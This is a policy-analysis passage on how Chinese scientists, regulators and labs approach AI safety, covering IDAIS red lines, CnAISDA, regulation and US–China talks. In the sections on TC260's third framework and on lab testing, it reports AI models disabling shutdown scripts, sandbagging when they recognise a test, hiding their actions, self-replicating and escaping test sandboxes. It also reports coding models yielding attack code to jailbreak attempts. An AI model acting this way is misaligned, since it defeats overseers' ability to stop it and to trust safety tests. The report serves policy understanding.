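The group's main joint work with foreigners is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao started the series in October 2023 with Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. At each meeting, Chinese and Western participants sign a joint statement. The meetings are Track II dialogues, in which experts and former officials discuss policy without formally representing their governments.

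| Meeting | What the signatories asked for | Chinese signatories included |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Specific red lines, and registration of the most powerful models | Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi, Zhang Peng |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, and proof of safety from developers | Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi, Tang Jie |
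| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that an international body can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start | Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Wei Kai |
| London, April 2026 | Testing, delayed release and restricted access for models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

The lists for the first four meetings come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks from AI*, and the London names come from Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

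The Oxford signatories wanted governments to be able to shut down an AI system "including all copies", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The Beijing signatories later specified the red lines, which the Oxford signatories had not yet done. They asked for a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their creators. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the rule on deception protects the others by forbidding any system that can consistently mislead designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross them.

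The Beijing participants also met senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials were enthusiastic about the statement. That account comes from the scientists' side, and the officials' enthusiasm does not commit them to anything.

The participants in Venice called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed a way to enforce the Beijing red lines. Under the plan in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross the lines. States could then make access to their markets depend on meeting global standards. The participants also wanted more research on verification, because one state has little reason to hold back if it cannot check what the other is doing.

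The Shanghai statement of July 2025 was mainly about deception. Its signatories moved from predicting danger to describing existing systems, some of which, they wrote, had shown the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts at control. They asked governments to require safety evaluations, attempts by testers to make a model misbehave, and monitoring before and after release. The Chinese signatories included Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at CAICT, and a co-founder of the model developer StepFun. Zhou attended but is not on the published list, which includes two researchers from his laboratory. Zeng Yi, who had signed the three earlier statements, is also missing. A scheduling problem could explain either absence just as well as a disagreement could.

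The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt mainly with misuse. In Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the participants predicted that within a year non-state actors with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate the response. They mentioned loss of control only as one of the larger risks still to come.

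The London participants wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay a release. They wanted a "legal compact" to back this up because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. They considered delays especially important for open-weight models, which cannot be withdrawn after release. They also asked developers of such models to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, while admitting that this would only slow its spread. These requests would affect Chinese companies more than most American ones, since Chinese companies publish more of the largest open models.

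The subject may have changed because AI systems had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, which made attacks an urgent concern. Governments may also find misuse easier to discuss because they can blame someone else for it. Other unofficial talks had also turned to misuse. In February 2026 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, jointly asked other countries to make misuse of biotechnology by non-state actors a shared priority.

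Signing these statements binds a company only loosely. Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, signed the Beijing red line against autonomous self-improvement, and Tang Jie, the company's founder, signed the Venice statement, which cited the Beijing red lines. In 2026 Tang made "full self-training" part of the company's plan. That plan is compatible with the red line if people approve each improvement, but an outside inspector would need to check whether they do.

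The number of international meetings can also make the Chinese safety community look larger than it is, because the same people may take part in several of them. Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou all sit on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), another international effort on AI safety.

### Two Chinese scholars on Capitol Hill

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public meeting in Washington on existential risk from AI. Wong's *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026) reports that Xue Lan and Zeng Yi took part by video, alongside Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) dates the event to 30 April, possibly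 because of the time difference with Beijing.

Zeng Yi said scientists had neither the evidence nor a practical method to keep superintelligence from causing catastrophe. Sanders asked Xue whether countries had come together on AI as they had on nuclear war and pandemics. Xue answered that they were trying, but "not enough and not very effective". He gave three reasons: people cannot see the risks clearly, the technology changes faster than the rules, and the rivalry between the major AI powers makes it hard to design anything together.

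When asked what China itself was doing, Xue described regulators who act quickly, accept gaps and fill them later. He said they try to work with companies and save heavy punishment for clear dangers to the public, but that the system still had "weaknesses and problems". As examples of China's measures, he cited laws on personal data and cybersecurity, the rules on generative AI, and voluntary commitments by companies. Most of these concern information and data, so they only partly answered a question about existential risk.

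Xue also called the idea of a US–China race inaccurate, because an unexpected innovation could put companies from other countries ahead, but that would only add competitors to the race. His better argument was that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe", which gives each government a selfish reason to help the other with safety standards and emergency procedures. He also proposed that the two countries help poorer ones get access to AI, which matches what the Chinese government offers through its new international organisation. Neither Chinese speaker represented that government, and the host was one senator who could not negotiate for the US government.

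### China's answer to the AI safety institutes

The same circle created the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States had announced the first two such institutes in November 2023, at a summit in Bletchley Park that China attended. Several Chinese groups then wanted to become the country's equivalent. New bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some groups claimed the role on their websites before the government had chosen anyone. In September 2024, Zeng Yi presented a slide at the United Nations showing a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

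CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, but Fu Ying wrote about the launch in the *South China Morning Post* on 12 February, and Singer and colleagues reproduce part of a document that CnAISDA distributed in Paris. Their study of the organisation came out in June, which may be the source of the later date.

The members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and CCID, another research body under the industry ministry. The group uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number. Its listed leaders include Yao, Xue, Zhou, Zeng Yi and Wei Kai, and Fu Ying is its main public voice. CCID has little history in AI safety, and may be there to handle administration or to represent industry among people who mostly urge caution.

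The government made CnAISDA a network, so it did not have to choose one institution over the others. Canada, France and India have also built their AI safety institutes from existing bodies. The British and American institutes, by contrast, are government bodies that test models themselves. In 2025 the British institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, while CnAISDA had no known staff, research team or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. CnAISDA's members test models, but it has no known legal power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

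It has ties to the state, but their nature is unclear. Fu Ying said that it had government support, and an official of the NDRC, the planning ministry, later confirmed this publicly, according to AI Frontiers. Neither explained who supervises it. Singer and colleagues suspect the Party backed it mainly to have a place in international discussions. That would explain why it has a foreign-language website and no inspectors.

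The founders still used strong language in the Paris document. They wanted agreed thresholds to give early warning of AI systems with "catastrophic or existential" potential, and the means to stop dangerous models from spreading. The name is more diplomatic, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Chinese companies renewed a set of safety commitments under CnAISDA's name. DeepSeek, the country's best-known developer, had signed the first version in December 2024 but did not sign the second, which suggests that CnAISDA depends on persuasion even at home. In March 2025, the United States made cooperation harder for foreign partners by putting the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign organisations on security grounds. The listing does not forbid conversation, but it makes American researchers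 nervous about where the limits are.

### How many people share the concern?

In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities.

| Statement or question | Agreed or supported | Disagreed or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
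| AI will be developed safely without US–China cooperation | 26% | 61% |
| Pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% |

Although the students were optimistic, they did not oppose rules, and more than a third would have supported a pause. They ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. AI also came last in an American survey that used a similar question. When Corvino and Li asked which AI risk concerned the students most, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. These results are compatible, since a student can consider extinction unlikely and still think it the worst thing AI could do.

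The answers on regulation and cooperation are the ones to treat most cautiously, because both majorities agreed with the government's position. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. American polls also found large majorities for regulating AI, so fear of disagreeing with the government is not the only possible explanation for the Chinese result. Students at two elite universities in Beijing are also a poor sample of the country.

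In 2023, Zeng Yi's research centre asked a wider Chinese sample about a pause in AI development. About 27% supported a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and another 6% wanted to halt all large models. Zeng Yi had signed an open letter calling for the six-month halt, so about two-thirds of respondents did not go as far as he did. But 91% wanted an ethics and safety framework to be compulsory for large models used in public-facing services. In a separate survey of students and scholars in AI-related fields, 76% thought AI could reach or exceed the human level, though most did not expect this before 2050.

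All these people answered before DeepSeek's breakthrough and before AI agents could do a day's skilled work, so their answers don't measure opinion in late 2026. In July 2026 Xue still described China as one of the countries most positive about AI. His explanation was that Europeans and Americans remember the painful adjustments of earlier industrial revolutions, whereas the technologies reached China only after they had matured. This may be partly right, but China's own industrialisation was painful too, and decades of rising incomes could also make people trust new technology.

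Other experts besides the six are also concerned. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy, has compared some AI risks to the first atomic bomb, which alarmed people at once, and others to the slow pollution from chemical fertilisers. Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, has warned that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Many other Chinese experts worry more about jobs, wasted investment or falling behind.

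### Are they licensed messengers?

Some Americans doubt that China has a real debate about these risks. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a Washington defence think tank, told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC". A more suspicious view is that Beijing lets a few respectable people talk about extinction so that Americans will slow down while Chinese companies catch up.

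The dates of these statements make it less likely that they were propaganda for foreigners. In 2015 Huang Tiejun published an article on a machine "superbrain" that could surpass people and improve itself. He was hopeful about the result, but wrote that it was unclear whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six co-authors wrote about technical defences against the dangers of AGI. Logogram finds the paper confused in places, for example when it proposes evolving human values inside a computer and then calls this extremely difficult. Propaganda for foreigners would probably have been more coherent. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Zhang Bo told a conference in Wuzhen that people had "already lost control" of neural networks while these were still rudimentary. Huang Tiejun, Zhang Bo and Zhou made many of their statements in Chinese, at events for Chinese audiences, with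 no effort to publicise them abroad.

The best-known signatures are less convincing. Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun both signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. Chinese companies were well behind OpenAI at the time, so a pause would have helped them catch up. Two months later, Zeng Yi signed a one-sentence statement that compared extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war but made no specific demands.

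Chinese signatories risked more when they signed requests that would restrict Chinese developers. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register powerful models and be able to stop dangerous ones, inside China as well as abroad. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin went further in London by asking for delays to open-weight releases, which were China's main success in AI abroad. Their request may have been closer to official thinking than it looked, since the Commerce Ministry proposed licences for some open-source AI exports six months later.

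None of these people has openly opposed a settled Party policy, and their tone changes with the audience. In Washington, Xue said that China and the United States shared interests and that China's system had problems. Three months later, in the *People's Daily*, he praised Xi's "vision and foresight" and said there was little reason to expect more from the United States on AI governance. He may believe all of it, but he could criticise China only in Washington. Fu Ying's defence of open models also suited Chinese companies, and Xiao's request for a halt to sanctions suits the Foreign Ministry.

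They are therefore licensed in the sense that the state tolerates their warnings and benefits from them abroad. There is much weaker evidence that anyone told them what to say, especially for Huang Tiejun and Zhang Bo, who were writing and speaking about these dangers before the subject was of much use to the government. But being sincere does not mean they will give up much for safety. Huang Tiejun has said that people should invest as much in responding to the risks as in developing the technology, but the academy he chairs has not been a major producer of safety research.

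## Have safety concerns changed what the Chinese state does?

The scientists and former diplomats who warn about losing control of AI depend on the state to impose limits. Since 2023, Chinese leaders have spoken about this danger more often and more plainly, and regulators have described it in increasing detail. Developers' legal duties have changed much less and still mostly concern the content that models may generate for the public.

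### From a "stop button" to "loss of control"

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". In a passage that MIRI quotes, he wanted to ensure that mankind could "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang said that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He hoped that rules made under the UN would turn AI into "Ali Baba's treasure cave" rather than "Pandora's Box". Both men were addressing foreigners, and neither announced any limit on Chinese companies in these passages.

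Xi raised the subject later. Rebecca Arcesati writes in DigiChina's forum that he gave a warning at the January 2026 Politburo session, but while discussing future technologies in general. In his Shanghai keynote that July, he made his first known mention of 失控 (loss of control) as a danger specific to AI.

Foreign readers could easily miss Xi's stronger line. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes only his milder line that AI should remain under human control. The bilingual text of his keynote has both ideas in both languages, so the official translators did not leave out the stronger one.

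| Chinese | Close translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | The more promptly we must improve measures against loss of control | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | Always under human control | "always under human control" |
| 内生和衍生风险 | Risks that arise within AI and risks that derive from it | "inherent and secondary risks" |
| 发展和安全并重 | Equal weight for development and safety | "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |

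The only substantive difference is in the last row. Xi told his Chinese audience that safety and development matter equally, while the English version mentions only the emphasis on safety. If the translators changed the balance at all, they made Xi sound more cautious to foreigners than he did at home.

Arcesati thinks the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" might mean that Xi is worried about flaws in the design of models. The phrase comes from the regulators, who use it broadly. Both terms appear in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee guided by the CAC, the internet regulator. The framework's inherent risks include models that deceive their testers, biased training data, and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. Its secondary risks range from damage to social structures and ethics to AI that escapes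 human control. An official who repeats Xi's phrase could therefore have almost any of these problems in mind.

Arcesati also doubts that China's leaders share foreign researchers' worry that an AI system's goals may not match its makers'. The day before the keynote, the Party's main theoretical journal published an essay that seemed to define human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power. Xue Lan similarly worries that people will hand their thinking over to machines.

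The conference that Xi opened also issued a chair's statement, which went further than his speech by asking the world's leading AI companies to develop AI prudently, add guardrails to large models and deploy frontier models safely. It named finance, electricity, communications and transport as systems at risk. Most of the leading companies were American, so the request put little burden on China. But it also applied to the Chinese company Moonshot, which had released Kimi K3 around the time the conference opened.

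### What a developer has to do

China's binding rules on AI mostly date from before this change of language. After the CAC issued its rules on generative AI in 2023, it did not rush to add new binding ones, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The CAC has kept its influence through the framework that TC260 updates every year.

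| Instrument | What a developer must do | Who checks | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Go through a security assessment and keep prohibited content out of a public service | The CAC | Content |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Nothing by law | Nobody directly, though regulators can use it as a yardstick | Content, applications and dangerous capabilities |
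| Emergency-response guide, September 2025 | Prepare for incidents and report significant ones | The company first, then regulators | Content, data and cyberattacks |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, October 2025 | Nothing new | Nobody, since it adds no duty | General support and oversight |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour | The CAC leads, and outside assessment is optional | Applications, including "operational loss of control" |

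The 2023 rules have the most force. Under them, Baidu had to wait months to release its chatbot. Kristy Loke writes in Asia Society's collection that the rules focus on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive material. She adds that the State Council told regulators to keep prohibitions narrow and not to deter companies that innovate in good faith.

The rules also exempt scientific research and the open release of models, where dangerous capabilities would matter most. They apply to companies that offer AI services, so a laboratory could train a model that is very good at hacking and post its weights online without being covered. Chinese legal scholars and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote in *Science* that misuse of open models could bring "extreme risks", and suggested more caution with frontier models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter on Chinese policy and research,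 covered the article in its autumn 2025 issue.

That issue also explains why the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, does so little. It is in the chapter on support and promotion, which lists things the state intends to do. The state promises to support research, supply data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and oversight, but the article imposes no new duties on companies.

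In its more practical emergency-response guide, TC260 advises companies to form response teams, hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and suspend or retrain a model that causes harm. The guide sorts incidents into four levels of severity. A flood of AI-made misinformation that threatens national security belongs in the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data in the second. The guide briefly mentions cyberattacks that use AI, but not other dangerous misuse or loss of control, so a company whose model copied itself to another server would have to decide which type of incident that was. Still, teams and reporting channels set up for misinformation could later handle more dangerous incidents.

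The guidelines on agents, which the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026, come closest to regulating how an AI system behaves. The Straits Times reports that under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. "Operational loss of control" covers much smaller events than a machine takeover, presumably including an agent deleting a company's files because it misread an instruction.

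China is preparing technical standards for AI agents. TC260 listed agent safety and AI guardrails among its priorities for 2026, according to AI Safety in China. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs a new standards group, and he asked it to anticipate frontier risks at its first meeting in March. His vice-chairs include people from a police research institute and a state centre for testing information security, so the group covers both frontier risks and the security services' more traditional concerns. A standards body has also published a 90-page report that describes 11 threats from agents and proposes eight standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

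The same update covers a new regulation on AI companions, which are chatbots that offer emotional company. The regulation bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14. The state can therefore still issue specific AI rules quickly when it sees a social harm that it knows how to regulate.

A general AI law is much further off. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human existence. The winter issue of AI Safety in China reports that he admits Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law. In August 2026 a Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its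 research on legislation, a stage that comes well before a bill.

Beijing can already stop a company without Zhou Hui's law. The CAC had Toutiao blocked in 2018, years before it had a rule on algorithms. A law would matter more at an earlier stage, by making every frontier developer test for dangerous capabilities and show the results to someone else.

### Three versions of one framework

The framework is not binding, so it is a better guide to what regulators and their advisers think than to what companies must do. Its wording on loss of control has become more specific each year.

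In its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* of September 2024, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtained resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. The second version, a year later, added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first, and made "preventing loss of control" one of its principles. It also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

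TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026. It developed the framework with a CAC technical centre, research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). By then the committee could cite reports of models changing or disabling the script meant to shut them down. Others had reportedly recognised a test and deliberately performed worse, or hidden what they had done, and some had broken out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model or to trust a safety test, which is also Andrew Yao's argument about deception.

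In the preface, TC260 wrote that AI had begun to show signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction might go beyond what humans can foresee and control. Several Chinese laboratories were trying to build self-improving AI at the time. The committee asked for vigilance but did not ask the laboratories to stop.

TC260 was unusually candid about open-weight models, warning that users can remove their safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy after a flaw is found. It also criticised closed models because their makers alone set the safety rules and outsiders find it hard to audit the models.

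The framework is about growth as well as safety. Its general principles call promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). On catastrophic risks, the committee promises only to study guidelines that others could agree on.

In a Chinese television interview, Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared the voluntary framework to a ruler that officials can hold up against the companies they supervise (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise expected the second version to preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The guidelines on agents, which arrived eight months later, partly confirm this. But regulators don't have to judge companies against the framework, and a company that ignores the advice on shutdown breaks no law.

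### What the laboratories test

The Shanghai AI Laboratory does some of the most direct work on loss of control. In one experiment, its researchers gave 21 language models control of a simulated service and tested whether they would copy themselves without being told to. In one scenario, demand on the system suddenly rose, and in the other, someone was reducing the resources the model ran on. The researchers recorded whether each model identified a need to act, decided to replicate, succeeded, and checked that the copy had done its job. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication. The scenarios gave the models a reason to copy themselves, so the result does not measure how often this would happen in ordinary use. It does show that a model may replicate for a harmless purpose, such as keeping a service running, without seeking power.

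The laboratory also helped build PACEbench, a test of hacking ability on networks of several machines with real defences. None of the seven models in the 2025 study got past the defences, and the researchers concluded that AI was not yet a significant threat in real attacks. But in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the closed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

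The laboratory is skilled at testing, but Paul Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to another developer's model before release, or that its findings affect whether a regulator approves the model. It also trains its own models, so it would be judging its competitors.

CAICT has tested whether Chinese models help hackers. In November 2025 it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced tricks to get around their safeguards.

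CAICT's accompanying report on AI safety explains why such tests came before work on loss of control. CAICT weighed the severity of each danger against its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control scored very high on severity but low on the other two, so CAICT gave it medium-to-low priority. CAICT also noted that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. Ranking loss of control this low was defensible in 2025, but the incidents TC260 listed ten months later make the low likelihood score much harder to defend.

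Companies have recently begun to make some sacrifices for safety. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which had found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and other widely used software, but delayed publishing its weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai also added safeguards against malicious requests, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company admitted it cannot control how people modify the model once the weights are public.

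Z.ai argues that defenders need open models too, and it has a good example. After OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face investigated with Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 because the more restricted American models were less useful for the work. Delaying a model's release can help defenders if they use the model to repair important software before attackers get it, but after the release both sides have the same tool.

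Moonshot tried to weaken the model itself by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement, and Moonshot still released a model far better at hacking than its last one. A model that is good at programming can probably infer much of what the missing material would have taught it, and users of an open model can train it on such material themselves. The step matters mostly as a precedent, because Moonshot knowingly gave up some performance on a skill that customers also want for defence.

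These cases are recent and few. Alvin Wang Graylin, who talked to Chinese developers for Asia Society at the July conference, found that most treated safety as compliance with government rules and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several told him that American chip restrictions make safety worse because laboratories short of computing power cut corners on testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, though thorough testing does use a lot of computing power. In May, Concordia AI's monitoring found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Both findings are what one would expect if companies do what the state checks, since no binding rule requires them to test for loss of control.

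### Concern, reputation or control?

Writing in the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers two explanations for the change in the leaders' language. The first is that while Chinese models lagged, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, they face the problem too. The second is that China wants to lead AI governance, so it has to show that it shares other countries' concerns. Lu mentions the appeal for red lines that more than 200 researchers and former heads of state signed in 2025.

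The dates only partly support the idea that approaching the frontier caused the concern. Zhang Jun asked for a stop button in 2023, when Chinese models were well behind, and TC260 described machines competing with humans for control before DeepSeek's breakthrough. In 2026, higher-ranking people began to voice the concern. As late as November 2025, experts at a conference organised by the CAC warned of dangers to human survival, while the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI. Eight months later, Xi himself raised loss of control. The progress of Chinese models may explain why an idea that diplomats and specialists already held reached the top leadership.

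Officials also fear other countries' models. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. This is a real security concern, but it can lead officials to demand stronger Chinese AI as easily as restraint.

Concern for China's reputation abroad explains the setting of many of the statements. Zhang Jun, Ding and Xi all spoke to international audiences, and Xi did so the day after WAICO's founding agreement was signed. A government that mainly wanted a good name abroad would make speeches and avoid burdensome duties at home, and Article 20 fits that pattern. But it would have less reason to raise AI safety in a closed Politburo meeting or to give Chinese developers detailed advice on agents. The third framework was released in September, shortly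 before a planned meeting between Xi and President Trump, but the timing may not have been diplomatic, since both earlier versions also came out in September.

The third possibility is that "safety" mostly gives the Party another reason to control information and companies. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice the word means security and information control. The Chinese term, 安全, covers both safety and security, which makes it easy to shift between them. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the second framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. An official who cares only about stability could support that framework. Kendra Schaefer expects Xi's speech to bring more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may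 publish. The CAC could use the same tests to check models for both hacking skills and forbidden political answers.

But political control does not explain why TC260 described models that sabotage their own shutdown, since censors have no use for that. Nor does it easily explain why the state tolerates open weights, which let users strip out political restrictions along with other safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. The benefits, including foreign goodwill and the use of Chinese technology in workflows around the world, apparently outweighed it. The draft export controls of October 2026, whose motive is unclear, may mean that this balance is changing.

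The Party's interest in control best explains which rules have force, because the strictest ones still concern content. Genuine concern about safety better explains the technical detail in the newer documents, especially on cyberattacks. The state's motives all give it reason to prevent an attack, which could damage Chinese infrastructure, threaten public order, and embarrass China abroad if a Chinese model carried it out. That may be why the first Chinese companies to give something up for safety did so over hacking. By contrast, no model that resists shutdown in a laboratory has yet hurt anyone in China, and no official has had to answer for one.

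## What have official talks between China and the United States produced?

Some AI safety measures need both governments, because a system that escapes control in one country can do damage in the other. By early December 2026, American and Chinese officials had agreed on a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons, a standing dialogue on AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The American side had also described an understanding about military AI. None of this limits what companies in either country may build.

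### From Bletchley to Lima

On 1 November 2023, at the first international summit on AI safety, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They promised to cooperate but took on no duties. Two weeks later, Presidents Xi and Biden met near San Francisco and agreed to start talks on AI between their governments.

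Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes them as "setting up the table", because the two sides issued no joint statement and planned no joint project. The Americans called the meeting "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, especially the export controls on chips. China also wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, which the Americans did not endorse.

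Observers often say that Washington sent technical experts to Geneva and Beijing sent diplomats, which is roughly right about who was in charge. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, with officials who specialised in AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, which also included the ministries for science, planning and industry and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

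Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published by AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva meeting with this agreement. The meeting may have helped, but the presidents' staff could have negotiated a one-sentence statement without it.

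The sentence covers only the final decision, not AI that interprets radar and satellite data or recommends a response, so a president with ten minutes to act on a machine's false warning would still be "in control". It also includes no way to verify compliance. Still, the two leaders had never before jointly ruled out any use of AI.

### Two years without talks

The two governments agreed to hold a second round of the Geneva talks, but it never took place. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in safety talks, and negotiations over AI were mostly about chips.

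Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet announced anything formally, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of a "protocol" of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Bessent cited Anthropic's Mythos as an example of how fast the models were improving.

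The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which suggests an interest in safety that goes beyond keeping models from criminals. Trump sounded less committed than either of them. He told Fox News it was hard to talk about guardrails while the two countries were competing, though he also said he wanted some.

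Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported in early September that they would be the first official talks between the two countries devoted exclusively to AI in Trump's second term. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng ultimately discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of their trade negotiations. The Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism. That description is accurate only because it is limited to the trade mechanism, since the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva.

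### Two versions of the September agreement

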